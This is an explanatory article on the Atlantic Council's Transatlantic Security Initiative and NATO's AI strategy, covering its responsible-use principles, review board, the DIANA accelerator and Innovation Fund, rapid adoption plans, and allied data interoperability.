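# The Atlantic Council's Transatlantic Security Initiative on NATO's AI strategy and emerging technologies

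## The Initiative and the NATO policies it addresses

The Transatlantic Security Initiative is the NATO programme of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is a military alliance of thirty-two North American and European countries. Since 2019 its members have been trying to agree on how their armed forces should adopt artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technology. Since 2020 the Initiative has held meetings on this question and published reports on commercial technology, military data and command systems, and the ways an enemy might attack military AI. The NATO policy behind this work consists of a 2021 AI strategy with six principles for responsible use, a review board that followed in 2022, and a revised strategy from 2024.

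### How the Initiative works

Former US secretaries of state Dean Acheson and Christian Herter founded the Atlantic Council in 1961, according to InfluenceWatch's *Atlantic Council*, a critical profile that counts sixteen centres and programmes there. The Initiative is part of the Council's Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security, named after General Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to two US presidents. On the Initiative's page, the Council lists its staff's work as public and private meetings, research, study trips, publications and commentary. Technology is one of several subjects the Initiative covers. In October 2026 the page carried pieces on undersea cables, Russian sabotage and the European Union's Arctic strategy, and only one issue brief on how NATO adopts technology.

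Most of the Initiative's substantive work appears in long reports by named authors. Davis (2023), a typical example, covers the alliance's C4ISR (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), the systems forces use to see, decide and give orders. Gordon Davis, a retired US major general and former NATO deputy assistant secretary general for defence investment, spent a year on research and interviews for the report, which was then presented to officials and industry at a public event.

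Some of the Initiative's work is private. For *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), it brought policy experts and scholars to an unclassified workshop in Washington under Chatham House rules, which let participants use what they hear but forbid them to reveal who spoke. Kunertova had first surveyed open sources and interviewed experts. She used the workshop to test her assumptions, then wrote scenarios. People speak more freely under such rules, but readers cannot tell who held which view, or whether other guests would have held different ones.

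The Initiative's authors are often insiders. In 2022, Davis interviewed serving officers including Lieutenant General David Julazadeh, then in charge of capability development at the NATO command responsible for modernising the alliance's forces. Julazadeh also wrote the Initiative's issue brief of October 2026. This closeness helps the authors describe NATO's procedures in a detail that few outsiders could match, but it also makes them less likely to doubt the alliance's basic assumption that it needs more of this technology and needs it sooner.

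Other parts of the Council work on related subjects, and their output is easy to mistake for the Initiative's. Forward Defense, a separate programme within the same Scowcroft Center, held a private workshop in October 2023 with NATO's Allied Command Transformation, where Julazadeh served. The workshop covered multidomain operations, meaning coordinated military activity on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The memo *Expanding NATO's competitive mindset* (Manson 2023) summarised the results. Three months after the memo, the Initiative published its own report on the same subject. The GeoTech Center deals with technology policy more broadly. According to the Atlantic Council, it held a conference on responsible AI in June 2024 in partnership with the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services.

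The GeoTech Center and the Council's Future Europe Initiative also convened the best-known early discussion of a transatlantic AI partnership, on 28 October 2020. *The transatlantic alliance needs to work together to gain technological edge* (Golden, 2020) summarizes the speakers' views. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government. They wanted NATO members to speed up the responsible development of AI, share data, and set technical standards before China did. Schmidt's top priority was recruiting talent. Mircea Geoană, NATO's deputy secretary general, backed a common NATO approach, and Kim Jørgensen of the European Commission added that a larger bloc of allied economies would have more influence over standards. The event was not the Initiative's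 work, but it is part of the background to NATO's strategy, which followed a year later.

### Who backs the publications

NATO bodies were partners in two of the Initiative's four main publications in this field. The first, a 2020 essay volume, was published in partnership with NATO's Public Diplomacy Division as part of a project on "revitalizing public support for the Alliance". The NATO Office of the Chief Scientist funded the most recent, Kunertova's study, through its 2025 grants programme.

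Davis's 2023 report had a commercial partner, Leonardo DRS, which makes military electronics. The company's chief operating officer, John Baylouny, sat on the panel at the report's launch, according to the programme in the Atlantic Council's *Report launch*. *NATO Multidomain Operations* (Kramer, Dailey and Brodfuehrer, 2024) names no outside partner in its opening pages, where the Council printed the partners' names in 2020 and 2023.

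These arrangements invite two suspicions. A company that sells command and surveillance equipment gains if NATO buys more of it, and Davis did recommend that allies modernise, acquire and invest. When NATO pays for advice, it might prefer recommendations it finds acceptable.

Under the Atlantic Council's *Intellectual Independence Policy*, the Council takes no institutional positions, publications represent only their authors' views, and every donor must accept the Council's control over content and conclusions. The Council includes that condition in a written acceptance letter for any gift of $250 or more. Funding from non-US governments goes through a further review, in which the Council says donors must agree to public acknowledgement.

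Rules of this kind keep sponsors from rewriting a study's conclusions, but they do less to limit sponsors' influence over which questions are studied. A company can fund a study of command systems because almost any competent study will find them out of date. However, a recommendation that serves a sponsor's interest does not prove that the sponsor influenced it, since a retired general with no sponsor might well have recommended the same purchases. The useful test is whether the evidence for a recommendation would convince someone who did not know who had funded the study.

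Sponsorship disclosures can fail to reach readers, as a dispute that did not involve the Initiative showed. Responsible Statecraft (2023) reported that the broadcaster CNBC added an editor's note to a published column in January 2023. CNBC said it had not been told before publication that two energy companies from the United Arab Emirates were major sponsors of the Council's Global Energy Forum. The Council's communications director replied that the sponsorship appeared on its website, in its annual report and on signs at the event. Both statements can be true, since a reader of the column would not have seen any of those places. The Initiative's publications of 2020, 2023 and 2026 avoid this problem by naming the partner in the text.

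### *NATO 20/2020* and the question of influence

*NATO 20/2020*, an essay volume the Atlantic Council published in 2020, was the Initiative's first large contribution. It appeared around the time of that year's US presidential election. Its twenty essays, by thirty-eight contributors, each propose one thing NATO should do. Christopher Skaluba, then the Initiative's director and the volume's editor-in-chief, wrote in the foreword that the ideas were provocative by design, sometimes in conflict with one another and "sometimes impractical, at least in the near term". Proposals included membership for Mexico, an allied aircraft carrier group and the end of NATO's rapid response force.

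No essay in the volume is solely about AI. It comes up in proposals for other things, including a NATO bank, better digital systems, a larger cyber effort and a "digital Marshall Plan". The opening essay, by Karen Pierce, the British ambassador in Washington, came closest to making AI its main subject. She described an alliance preparing for AI, autonomous weapons and quantum computers, and cited China's use of AI in Xinjiang as a warning of what states might do to their own citizens. She also credited NATO with having already agreed a roadmap for such technologies at its London meeting in December 2019.

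The Council launched the book at an online event in December 2020, with Geoană as its first guest. According to NATO's published transcript, he praised the book and said it would inform the staff at headquarters. He also said that traditional arms control covered older weapons but nothing comparable existed for the new generation, and that democracies should build their values into it from the start. Ten months later, NATO's ministers endorsed principles meant for roughly that purpose.

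Geoană was also there to discuss a competing set of proposals, the 138 recommendations that the Reflection Group had just delivered. Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg had taken up the idea of an outside panel about a year earlier, after divisive statements by the French, Turkish and American presidents. The group, chaired by Wess Mitchell, an American, and Thomas de Maizière, a German, was to advise on how NATO should adapt over the coming decade. The Atlantic Council's bulletin *FAST THINKING* (2020) said that many of the ideas in *NATO 20/2020* "get traction" in the group's report. The only expert consulted for the bulletin was Skaluba, who edited *NATO 20/2020* and thought the report credible in both its strategy and its details.

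The volume and the group's report may well overlap, but the dates make it less likely that the volume influenced the report. The group had been working for months when the volume came out, and foreign ministers had received its report before Geoană spoke at the launch. The two documents also drew on common sources. The clearest example is China. Skaluba singled out its prominence in the group's report, and the volume proposes a partnership with Asian democracies against Chinese pressure, but NATO's leaders had already put China on the agenda in December 2019. Some of the volume's twenty proposals would also match some of the report's 138 even if the two had been written independently. Evidence of influence would have to be more specific, such as a draft that changed after its author read an essay, or a group member's account of where an idea came from, and the bulletin offers none.

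One essay urged NATO to "rethink and replace" its target of spending two per cent of national income on defence. The allies pledged five per cent in 2025, but it would also be rash to credit the essay for this.

NATO's leaders adopted a reform agenda at their Brussels summit in June 2021. It included a venture capital fund and DIANA, an accelerator for companies with technology useful to defence. The AI strategy followed in October.

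### The 2021 strategy and its six principles

Defence ministers endorsed the strategy, and NATO published a summary that lists four aims for the alliance and its members. The first is to set an example in developing and using military AI responsibly. The second is to speed up the adoption of military AI and improve interoperability, the ability of allies' forces and systems to exchange information and operate together. The third is to protect their own AI and their capacity to innovate. The fourth is to guard against malicious use of AI by states and other groups.

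The six principles of responsible use come at the front of the strategy. Allies agreed to follow them at every stage of a system's life, both for AI they develop and for AI they consider deploying. The summary contains no battlefield examples.

1. *Lawfulness.* Allies will develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law where they apply. Commanders could not lawfully rely on software that picks targets from drone video if it cannot tell an ambulance from a troop carrier.
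2. *Responsibility and accountability.* People must exercise appropriate judgement and care, and a human being remains clearly responsible. If a program proposes an artillery strike and the shells hit a school, an identifiable officer answers for the order.
3. *Explainability and traceability.* Systems must be "appropriately understandable", and reviewers must be able to examine their sources and procedures. An analyst who reads on a screen that a warehouse holds missiles should be able to find the images behind that judgement.
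4. *Reliability.* Each application needs an explicit, well-defined use, and testing must cover its safety, security and robustness within that use. A mine-hunting system that passed its trials in the Baltic has not yet passed them for the Mediterranean.
5. *Governability.* Operators must be able to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or switch off the system. The crew of an uncrewed patrol boat should be able to recall it when it starts to shadow a fishing vessel.
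6. *Bias mitigation.* Developers will take active steps to reduce unintended bias in applications and data. Suppose a face-matching system at the gate of a base learned mainly from pictures of men. It may turn away women soldiers more often, and somebody has to look for that before the system goes into service.

The second, third and fifth principles depend heavily on the word "appropriate", but NATO did not say how much understanding or human involvement is enough. The text does not require a person to approve each strike. This vagueness probably helped thirty governments with different laws and views on autonomous weapons to agree. The first principle adds no new legal duty for allies. Reliability is the most demanding of the six principles in practice, because testers can check a system against its stated use.

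NATO recognised that stating principles did not show that AI systems followed them. In December 2021 its assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, David van Weel, presented the strategy at a webinar of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the principles resembled those the US Defense Department had adopted in 2020, but came with a plan for verification. Van Weel wanted test centres alongside universities, where allies could check systems against common protocols. He also argued that allies should not write rules that would prevent them from defending themselves, since a defender would need AI to stop a swarm of AI-guided drones.

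The Initiative has engaged with NATO's AI strategy mostly indirectly. Its authors have tended to accept the strategy's aims and write about what those aims depend on, such as shared data, willing suppliers and protection against attack. Kunertova, for example, presents her study as the sort of foresight work the strategy encourages.

### The Review Board

In October 2022 defence ministers created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. Each member country nominates one person to the Board, who may be from government, a university, a company or civil society. That month the ministers also endorsed a plan for autonomous systems, in which NATO treated the same principles as the common baseline.

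The founding document (NATO, 2022) gives the Board two main tools. One is a set of practical guides, including a certification standard for responsible AI. This would be a process standard, specifying the steps a project team must follow rather than a score the finished system must reach. The other is self-assessment, in which the people in charge of AI projects within NATO's own organisation periodically assess how well they are following the principles. Nikos Loutas, who heads NATO's data and AI policy, described the Board's purpose as keeping the principles from being merely theoretical, according to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*.

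The Board's authority depends on who owns the systems. NATO's own projects must comply with the standard once the Board has issued it, but the guides are voluntary for national armed forces. NATO as an organisation owns rather little military equipment, chiefly surveillance aircraft and drones, while its members own the weapons and most of the sensors. The Board therefore has the least authority over the systems that could do the most harm. Its instructions also limit what it can require, since it must not raise "unnecessary barriers" to rapid adoption.

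The Board's progress has been hard to see from outside. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption*, an official page updated on 9 November 2026, records that the Board first met in February 2023 and began work on the certification standard. It lists no completion date for the standard. The timeline may be incomplete, but it would probably have included a finished standard.

### The 2024 revision and what followed

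Chatbots and image generators reached the general public after the first strategy. NATO's leaders endorsed a revised strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024. NATO kept the six principles unchanged and made only small changes to the four aims. Most of the new material is in the strategic context and the list of desired outcomes, which grew from six to nine.

The drafters distinguished narrow AI, built for one task, from "frontier" or "foundation" models that can perform many. The distinction matters for the reliability principle because a tool that finds mines has a well-defined use, while a general model can both summarise reports and suggest battle plans, and each use would need its own tests. The revision therefore devotes much more space to testing. NATO wants an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluation, verification and validation that uses the test centres affiliated with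 DIANA, but it admits that it first needs to know more about which laboratories, skilled testers and certification bodies exist.

Other additions are more practical. Allies are to take measurable steps to bring AI into their forces through NATO's defence planning process. The workforce will need retraining, and technical experts should work more closely with military operations. The revised version also lists concerns that the first summary barely mentioned or left out: a shortage of good public data for training models, the energy that large models consume, and accountability when people and machines work as a team. On disinformation, the 2021 text dealt mainly with campaigns to turn the public against military AI. The revised version goes well beyond this, warning of operations that could affect elections or demoralise armies in wartime.

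The document says it is vital for NATO to use generative AI, where applicable, as soon as possible, but later describes the safety concerns as significant, particularly for military use. NATO's answer is more testing, which is sensible, but the document sets no deadline for the testing system and does not say that adoption should wait for it.

NATO's timeline shows no further revision of the AI strategy up to November 2026, but policy has still moved towards faster adoption. In June 2025 NATO leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technological products into service within twenty-four months. A year later, they announced in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) that the alliance was "adopting powerful AI models" and developing a shared transatlantic computing cloud for warfare.

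The larger change may have come from Washington. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, argues that the second Trump administration has dropped many of the concerns on which NATO's strategy rested. It points to a presidential memorandum that calls for faster military adoption of the most advanced models, and to a new Pentagon AI strategy that puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints. According to the brief, European governments had assumed that weapons bought from the United States would keep complying with the agreed principles.

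The ICDS brief identifies a real European dependence on American suppliers, even though ICDS wants Europe to build its own AI industry and a change of emphasis in American documents does not amount to withdrawing from the principles. European allies are still committed to checking any system they buy for reliability and traceability. If the American supplier no longer designs its systems to allow those checks, the buyer may lack the access to carry them out.

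## Bringing commercial technology into allied forces

European allies that worry about depending on a few large American suppliers can buy from more companies. Many firms with useful AI, sensors or drones are young, sell mostly to civilian customers and have never dealt with a defence ministry. NATO set up DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund to reach their dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. DIANA gives companies grants and access to test sites, while the Fund buys shares in them. Neither equips national armies, so a company can succeed with both and still have no military customer.

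### Where the accelerator and the fund came from

In *Open a Bank*, an essay in *NATO 20/2020*, Bergmann and Cicarelli (2020) made the Initiative's first proposal in this area, a NATO bank modelled on the World Bank. Allies would pay in capital, probably in proportion to the size of their economies, and the bank would raise more on the bond markets. With a top credit rating, it could borrow cheaply and lend to every member at the same low rate. An eastern ally with ageing Soviet-designed fighters could then replace them on better terms than it would get alone. The bank would also pay for bridges, ports and new technology, and keep money ready for a crisis.

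The paper gave start-ups one sentence, suggesting that the bank could include a "venture capital arm and startup accelerator", mainly as protection against unwelcome foreign investors. Loans don't suit start-ups well. A government can repay a long loan for aircraft out of taxes, but a company with a prototype and no customers usually has no money to repay one. It needs a grant, or an investor who will risk losing the whole investment in return for a share of the business.

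The authors conceded that some allies might not invest even at very low rates. In an Atlantic Council podcast, they also discussed two harder objections: governments that struggled to maintain defence spending would have to find money for the bank, and most of what it would finance was already a European Union priority. The Center for American Progress' *NATO Should Create Its Own Bank, CAP Report Urges* proposed the same idea to the incoming Biden administration. The idea survives as a proposal for a Defense, Security and Resilience Bank. The Atlantic Council's *How a new global defense bank* traces the bank's history to a 2019 briefing for the NATO secretary general's office, a year before the essay.

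NATO's own advisers have a better claim to credit for DIANA and the Fund than Bergmann and Cicarelli's essay, which mentioned an accelerator and a venture arm in one sentence eight months before NATO's leaders approved DIANA. In July 2020 Stoltenberg announced an advisory group on emerging and disruptive technologies, NATO's term for those it expects to change warfare. Its twelve experts came from companies and universities, and their first report, for 2020, dealt with financing innovation and building a network for it. The NATO Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies' *Annual Report 2021* (2021) says the group had advocated both an accelerator network and a fund that takes shares in companies. The group's members then contributed to DIANA's charter and helped officials design the Fund, while nothing comparable connects the essay to the decisions.

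### Who pays, who chooses and what a company gets

DIANA is a NATO body that the allies finance jointly, and each ally has a seat on its board. It runs competitions, called challenges, each built around a defence or security problem. According to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025), winners receive grants without giving up any ownership. They also get business training, introductions to investors and military users, and access to test centres, most of which are in existing universities and research institutes.

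DIANA selected 150 companies and teams, which it calls innovators, for its 2026 programme, the largest so far. The network supporting them has 200 test centres and more than 600 mentors, according to NATO (2026). DIANA is taking forward AI and other software from ten companies, according to Halldale Group's *NATO Selects Ten Companies for Decision Challenge* (2026).

Only some allies pay into the Fund. Canada became the twenty-fifth member, and the first from North America, on 21 November 2026, as its Department of National Defence announced in *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026). Canada had first said in 2023 that it would join. Dina (2026), in *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m*, reports that the Canadian money takes total commitments past €1.1 billion. The United States and France are still not members.

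The Fund's managers choose its investments, buying stakes in start-ups and, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO's €1 billion venture fund seeks cutting-edge tech for defence dominance* (2026), in other investment funds. In September 2026 the Fund co-led an €11 million investment in the Swedish company Terasi, which planned to supply more of Europe's armed forces, hire staff and develop new products, according to Tech.eu's *NATO Innovation Fund co-leads €11M investment in Swedish defence tech outfit Terasi* (2026). Spread over the Fund's planned fifteen years, €1.1 billion comes to roughly €73 million a year for twenty-five countries, which is enough to help companies grow but far too little to replace government orders.

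The Advisory Group wanted the Fund to be "wholly separate" from DIANA, free to turn down DIANA's companies and to back others. The Fund gives priority to DIANA companies, but only those with headquarters in a participating country. An American company can therefore win a DIANA grant without getting priority at the Fund.

### One company's route to a contract

An imaginary start-up in Lisbon with twelve employees sells airports a network of cheap microphones, with software that recognises small drones by their sound. The steps and figures in this example are DIANA's.

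DIANA announces a challenge on protecting military sites from drones, and the company applies. For the 2025 programme, DIANA accepted 73 of over 2,600 proposals, less than 3%, according to *NATO DIANA Announces 15 Innovators to Move Forward to Next Phase*, a notice from COVE, a Canadian ocean-technology centre. If the company gets in, it receives a grant, a mentor who knows how armies buy things, and time at a test centre, where its engineers may discover that software trained beside runways fails next to a diesel generator.

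Only 15 of the 73 companies passed the next selection and entered the second phase, with €300,000 each. That was still more than the ten firms from the first cohort described in *NATO shepherds 10 firms whose tech could help the alliance* (Albon, 2024). A company that misses the second phase keeps its product and its shares but must pay for further military development itself. If it continues, it can approach the Fund or private investors, who will ask whether any army intends to buy the product.

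DIANA can help answer that through its Rapid Adoption Service, which lets armed forces try a product in realistic conditions before they buy it in quantity. Suppose the Portuguese army tries the microphones at an ammunition depot and the officers like them. The company may still not get a contract. The ministry may have no budget line for acoustic sensors, or may have to hold an open competition that a larger firm wins. If Lithuania is also interested, it may repeat the tests and hold its own competition. Because the technology is dual-use, sales to airports can keep the company alive during the wait, but they also give its owners a good reason to stop pursuing military sales.

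DIANA's general legal adviser, Thomas McSorley, described the same obstacle in November 2025. He said that nobody doubted the technology, the money and the need existed, and that "the real challenge is connecting supply and demand" (Innovation Origins, *DIANA aims to convert European innovations into military capability*, 2025).

### The Rapid Adoption Action Plan

NATO's remedy is its *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), which its leaders endorsed in June 2025. The plan sets a general target of twenty-four months for an ally to go from identifying a need to buying a product and integrating it into its forces. Market research should take about three months. Once the ally has found a candidate, testing and integration should take twelve. That leaves about nine months for the contract and everything else.

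Under the plan, NATO can award the Lisbon company's product an Innovation Badge once it has passed trials, so that other ministries know how far it has been tested and vetted. Companies can try products in conditions closer to real operations at permanent test areas called Innovation Ranges. Six countries, including Estonia, Italy and the Netherlands, announced the first of these. Through a voluntary partnership, Lithuania could buy a product that another member has already selected by competition, without running a second one. Ministries are also supposed to describe their problem, such as drones over a depot, before they choose equipment.

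Badges will probably work better for hardware than for AI, because a company may retrain its software a month after the trial. Allies would then need to know whether the badge still applies, since the plan keeps the principles of responsible use in force.

Most of the plan depends on national governments, which develop almost all military equipment. The plan has modest legal force. Joint purchasing is voluntary, funding has to come through national budgets, and the timetable may vary with the maturity of the product. John Ridge, the Fund's chief adoption officer, told DSEI Gateway that the plan was about "knitting best practice" from across the alliance. A NATO official has called the twenty-four-month target achievable, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable*. No one can test that before June 2027, when the period ends for needs that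 allies identified on the day the plan was endorsed.

NATO followed up in July 2026 with an Innovation Scale-Up Package. Allies agreed to link new challenges, where relevant, to contracting routes that they identify beforehand. In the Lisbon case, the ministry would know before the trial began how it could buy the microphones. This directly addresses McSorley's problem, and the need for it implies that many earlier challenges had no such route. Another measure, the NATO Engine, lists factories with spare capacity so that a company without its own production line can look for a manufacturer.

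### Criticism of the two institutions

Technology companies had asked for more than the leaders gave them. In February 2025 their European trade association, DIGITALEUROPE (2025), called for at least a quarter of allied common budgets to go to emerging technologies, and for purchases to be completed within months or even weeks. The Action Plan sets no minimum share and allows two years for purchases. The association's members would profit from its proposals. Buying an AI system within weeks also leaves little time to test it, although two years is a long time for a small company to wait for its first order.

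DIANA's results are harder to judge than its size. In January 2026 NATO reported that technology from more than 25 innovators had been adopted by allies or tested in operational environments. A test may not lead to any orders, so the figure could include very few purchases. The Advisory Group had proposed separately counting the innovators that win contracts. It also offered the best defence of DIANA, arguing that the first cohorts would need years to show their full effect and that its managers should resist pressure for quick results. That defence weakens with time, and DIANA launched its first challenges in June 2023.

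The group also warned that the Fund might lose its dual-use character. The group wanted technology that served both civilian and military ends, such as a naval system that could also catch illegal fishing boats. Writing before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it expected ordinary defence investment to become less attractive to investors. By July 2026, NATO reported that private investors were putting considerably more capital into defence, and its first public list of needs for innovators included land combat and deep strike. Medical evacuation and logistics are also on the list, so civilian uses remain, but military need now comes first. That change was reasonable after 2022, though the group would have considered it a risk.

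A smaller concern is DIANA's administration. DIANA resubmitted its accounts for both 2023 and 2024, according to the titles of the reports behind NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2023 Financial Statements* (2025) and *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025). A resubmission can follow a minor or a serious fault, but neither would show that DIANA had picked the wrong companies.

### John Watts on learning from allies

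The Initiative's main treatment of innovation is *Accelerating Transatlantic Defense Innovation in an Era of Strategic Competition*, an April 2024 Atlantic Council brief by John Watts, a fellow of Forward Defense. Watts writes about what the United States could gain from its allies' inventions. He mentions DIANA only in passing and does not mention the Fund. In his account, innovation consists of new concepts, technologies and attitudes. He argues that a change of attitude lets people try a new concept, and technology lets them carry it out.

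Watts cites Ukrainian battlefield software as an example of new concepts. Local developers built Kropyva, an app that helps aim artillery and shows where friendly troops are, and Delta, a cloud-based system that gives commanders a common picture of the battlefield. A chatbot lets civilians report enemy movements. Watts finds this software more interesting than the drones because it makes old equipment, including Soviet-made air defences, more useful. He admits that a country fighting for its existence accepts risks that a country at peace would not.

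Watts draws his examples of new technologies from Australia. Boeing and the Australian air force developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft intended to fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. Americans had devised this "loyal wingman" concept but had not yet fully developed it at home. Australia had a strong reason to fund it because it has a small population and a vast territory, and it later added about $250 million for an improved version. Watts also says that the programme "spawned" an underwater vehicle, the Ghost Shark, though a different company, Anduril, makes it. As examples of new attitudes, he cites specialities that larger allies could adopt, such as cyber defence in Estonia and sensors and quantum technology in the Netherlands, whose defence ministry cooperated on the brief.

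Neither Ukraine nor Australia belongs to NATO, and neither case came out of a NATO programme. In both, a single government knew what it needed and worked with developers to get it. One of the world's largest defence contractors made Ghost Bat, so its development shows little about how a start-up could supply an army. The two cases support tying challenges to a committed buyer more than they support Watts's main recommendation, which is to extend existing arrangements to more countries.

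He names three. DIANA already included every NATO ally when he wrote, so it could gain new countries only from outside the alliance. This began on 29 October 2026, when DIANA and Ukraine signed a memorandum on developing and testing technology together (NATO, 2026). Ukraine's Ministry of Defence calls it DIANA's first such agreement with a partner country and expects extra funding for joint projects (*Ukraine and NATO DIANA sign a memorandum to deepen defense innovation cooperation*, 2026). If Ukrainian developers bring their practice of revising software with soldiers at the front, DIANA may learn as much from them as they do from NATO's standards.

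The second is AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. The third is the US National Technology and Industrial Base, a legal framework that groups American defence industry with that of a few close allies. Watts would open both to countries such as Sweden, Italy and the Netherlands. Ghost Bat does little to support enlarging AUKUS, because the aircraft first flew in early 2021, months before the partnership existed. Watts writes that initiatives like the industrial base have "arguably failed to live up to their potential", but he would still extend it because it draws attention to cooperation and may change attitudes. That may be true, but he gives no example of a product that reached an allied force because of it, and adding members would not remove whatever has held it back.

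One likely cause is the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules under which companies generally need a licence to share military equipment or technical data with foreigners, including allies. If the Lisbon company built a controlled American component into its microphones, it could need US approval to sell them to Lithuania. Watts argues that even small changes to these rules could greatly help joint work, but he does not propose a specific one. Later in 2024 the US State Department exempted much defence trade with Britain and Australia from licensing, but not trade with Sweden, Italy or the Netherlands.

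## Making allied data, command systems and drones work together

A product that one army buys may be of little use to a neighboring army. If Lithuania buys the Lisbon company's microphones and Latvia watches its border with another firm's radars, a drone that crosses from one country to the other will appear as two unrelated objects unless the systems can exchange data.

AI makes the old problem of getting allied systems to work together more serious. Recognition software learns from examples, and each ally holds only some of them. Software that combines reports from many sensors can use only the reports it receives in a compatible format. An autonomous vehicle also needs data on where friendly troops are, including those from other allied countries.

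Allies could all buy the same radios, computers and command software, but they would have to scrap serviceable equipment, give up national suppliers and upgrade at the same time. Alternatively, they could keep their different equipment and agree on a data format that specifies which part of a message gives the position, how to write the time and which code means "hostile". The format must also specify units, because a gunner cannot use an altitude of 300 without knowing whether it is in feet or metres.

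If each of the 32 allies had one command system and linked it separately to every other ally's, engineers would maintain 496 interfaces (32 × 31 ÷ 2). With a common format, they would maintain only 32 adapters, one for each ally, to translate its data into the common form and back. A thirty-third member would need one new adapter with the common format, or 32 new interfaces without it. These figures are illustrative, not NATO estimates, and the real ones would be higher because many armies run several command systems.

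A common format also limits what allies can share. *NATO's digital arsenal*, a 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gives the example of Link 16, NATO's secure standard for battlefield data. A radar turns its raw echoes ("plots") into confirmed targets ("tracks"), sends only the tracks over the network, and discards doubtful echoes as clutter. Faint echoes picked up by a radar on land and another on a ship might together reveal a cruise missile that neither radar could confirm alone, but no one compares them. AI is good at finding such patterns, but a standard that suited human operators may leave it too little data.

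### Digitalization before AI

Reynolds and Lightfoot (2020), in *Digitalize the enterprise*, an essay in *NATO 20/2020*, argued that NATO could expect no lasting advantage from AI until it had digitalized. They called digitalization the key to all seven technologies that NATO's scientists had identified as promising, which included AI, autonomy and quantum technology. They proposed that NATO begin with a "digital backbone" for command, surveillance, maintenance, supply and routine administration.

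Five larger changes would follow. NATO would use AI to sort data, run more realistic war games and study the leaders of hostile states. It would build a "data factory". It would post staff to places such as Silicon Valley and Tokyo while keeping them connected to headquarters, and offer pay and careers that attract digital specialists. It would also prepare for more automated warfare and help write the rules for it.

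The data factory would consist of channels for collecting data, places to store it, examples for training AI and centres where developers build algorithms. Suppose ten navies each hold recordings of Russian submarines. The factory would convert the recordings to one format, label each with the vessel that made the sound, train a program to tell the vessels apart and send that program to all ten navies. NATO would then supply its members with information as well as receive it.

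Reynolds and Lightfoot also wanted the factory to help win the "battle of the narrative", and proposed combining intelligence and public relations in one structure. This is risky, because people whose job is to persuade the public have an interest in which findings emerge. A larger problem is that the essay does not explain why a navy would volunteer its most secret recordings. Its models are Siemens and Airbus, where managers can order a department to hand over its data, but NATO cannot give a navy that order.

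### Davis on command and surveillance

Davis's *The Future of NATO C4ISR* (March 2023) treats willingness to share as the first problem. He cites interviews with seventeen serving or former NATO officers and officials, most conducted in the summer of 2022. Major General Tom Kunkel, who commanded NATO's radar aircraft, told him that the alliance "leaves so much data on the cutting floor". Van Weel described a commercial AI tool, then on trial at NATO's intelligence centre, that counted aircraft in satellite images and saved analysts hours of work.

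The report's best evidence on sharing comes from contrasting two cases. From 2014 the United States told allies that a new Russian missile broke the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, but it restricted the underlying intelligence. Several governments would not accept the finding on trust, and the allies did not endorse it unanimously until December 2018, four years later. In early 2022 the United States and others shared sensitive intelligence on Russia's plans for Ukraine, and the allies agreed quickly. The cases also differ in other ways, since commercial satellites could photograph the troops around Ukraine.

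Davis found that NATO had definitions for parts of its C4ISR, such as command and control, but none for the architecture as a whole. Paul Savereux, NATO's director of defence planning, told him that planners dealt with these capabilities in several separate areas and never added them up. One ally could therefore meet its target for radars, and another its target for headquarters, without anyone checking that the radars could send data to the headquarters. The definition Davis proposed covers every structure, system, network, policy and process that connects decision-makers, operators, intelligence staff and military capabilities. It excludes very little, and would help mainly if planners used it to track all the related targets together, as Davis recommended.

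His recommendations fall into five groups:

1. *Share.* NATO should carry out the data policy that defence ministers agreed in October 2021, so that all its bodies work within one framework. AI tools should sort shared intelligence as it arrives and flag what needs attention. Davis also wants measurable targets for sharing data, complete with the labels that describe it.
2. *Transform.* Standards for exchanging data should cover weapons and vehicles as well as office networks. Davis's model is a set of open standards from the US Defense Department. NATO would also need to fund the change and train people for it.
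3. *Implement.* NATO should define the architecture and draw its requirements from its new defence plans. Early AI and autonomy projects should improve the way it assigns sensors, analyses what they collect and distributes the results. The force that flies NATO's large surveillance drones could also take command of aircraft and sensors that nations contribute.
4. *Modernize.* This is the longest group. The commanders of the radar aircraft and the surveillance drones should get money for AI that recognises images and signals and helps plan maintenance. The drones need Link 16, cameras and equipment for intercepting signals. AI could also help radio networks reorganise themselves when an enemy jams them.
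5. *Invest.* Allies should speed up work on common standards, including standards for encryption equipment, and NATO should check whether national forces have adopted them. Davis would also put C4ISR problems to DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund.

The check on adoption is probably the most useful item. Davis reports that nations had not fully implemented NATO's existing standards for tactical data links, and a new standard does little for a country that has not implemented the previous one. The list is weaker as a guide to spending. Davis wants allies to fund, expand or accelerate nearly everything on it and gives no costs, so it would not help a minister decide whether to buy better drone cameras or a common system of data labels first.

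### Autonomous systems and cheap drones

NATO's main policy on uncrewed systems at the time was the Autonomy Implementation Plan of October 2022. In its public text, NATO says it wants a shared way of describing autonomous systems, common standards and doctrine, regular exercises with new equipment, protection against interference, and public trust. It also wants allies to be able to deploy "systems of systems" together, meaning separately built vehicles and sensors that operate as one force. NATO aligns itself with the guiding principles on autonomous weapons that the parties to a United Nations convention on conventional weapons endorsed in 2019. Under those principles, humanitarian law applies in full to such weapons.

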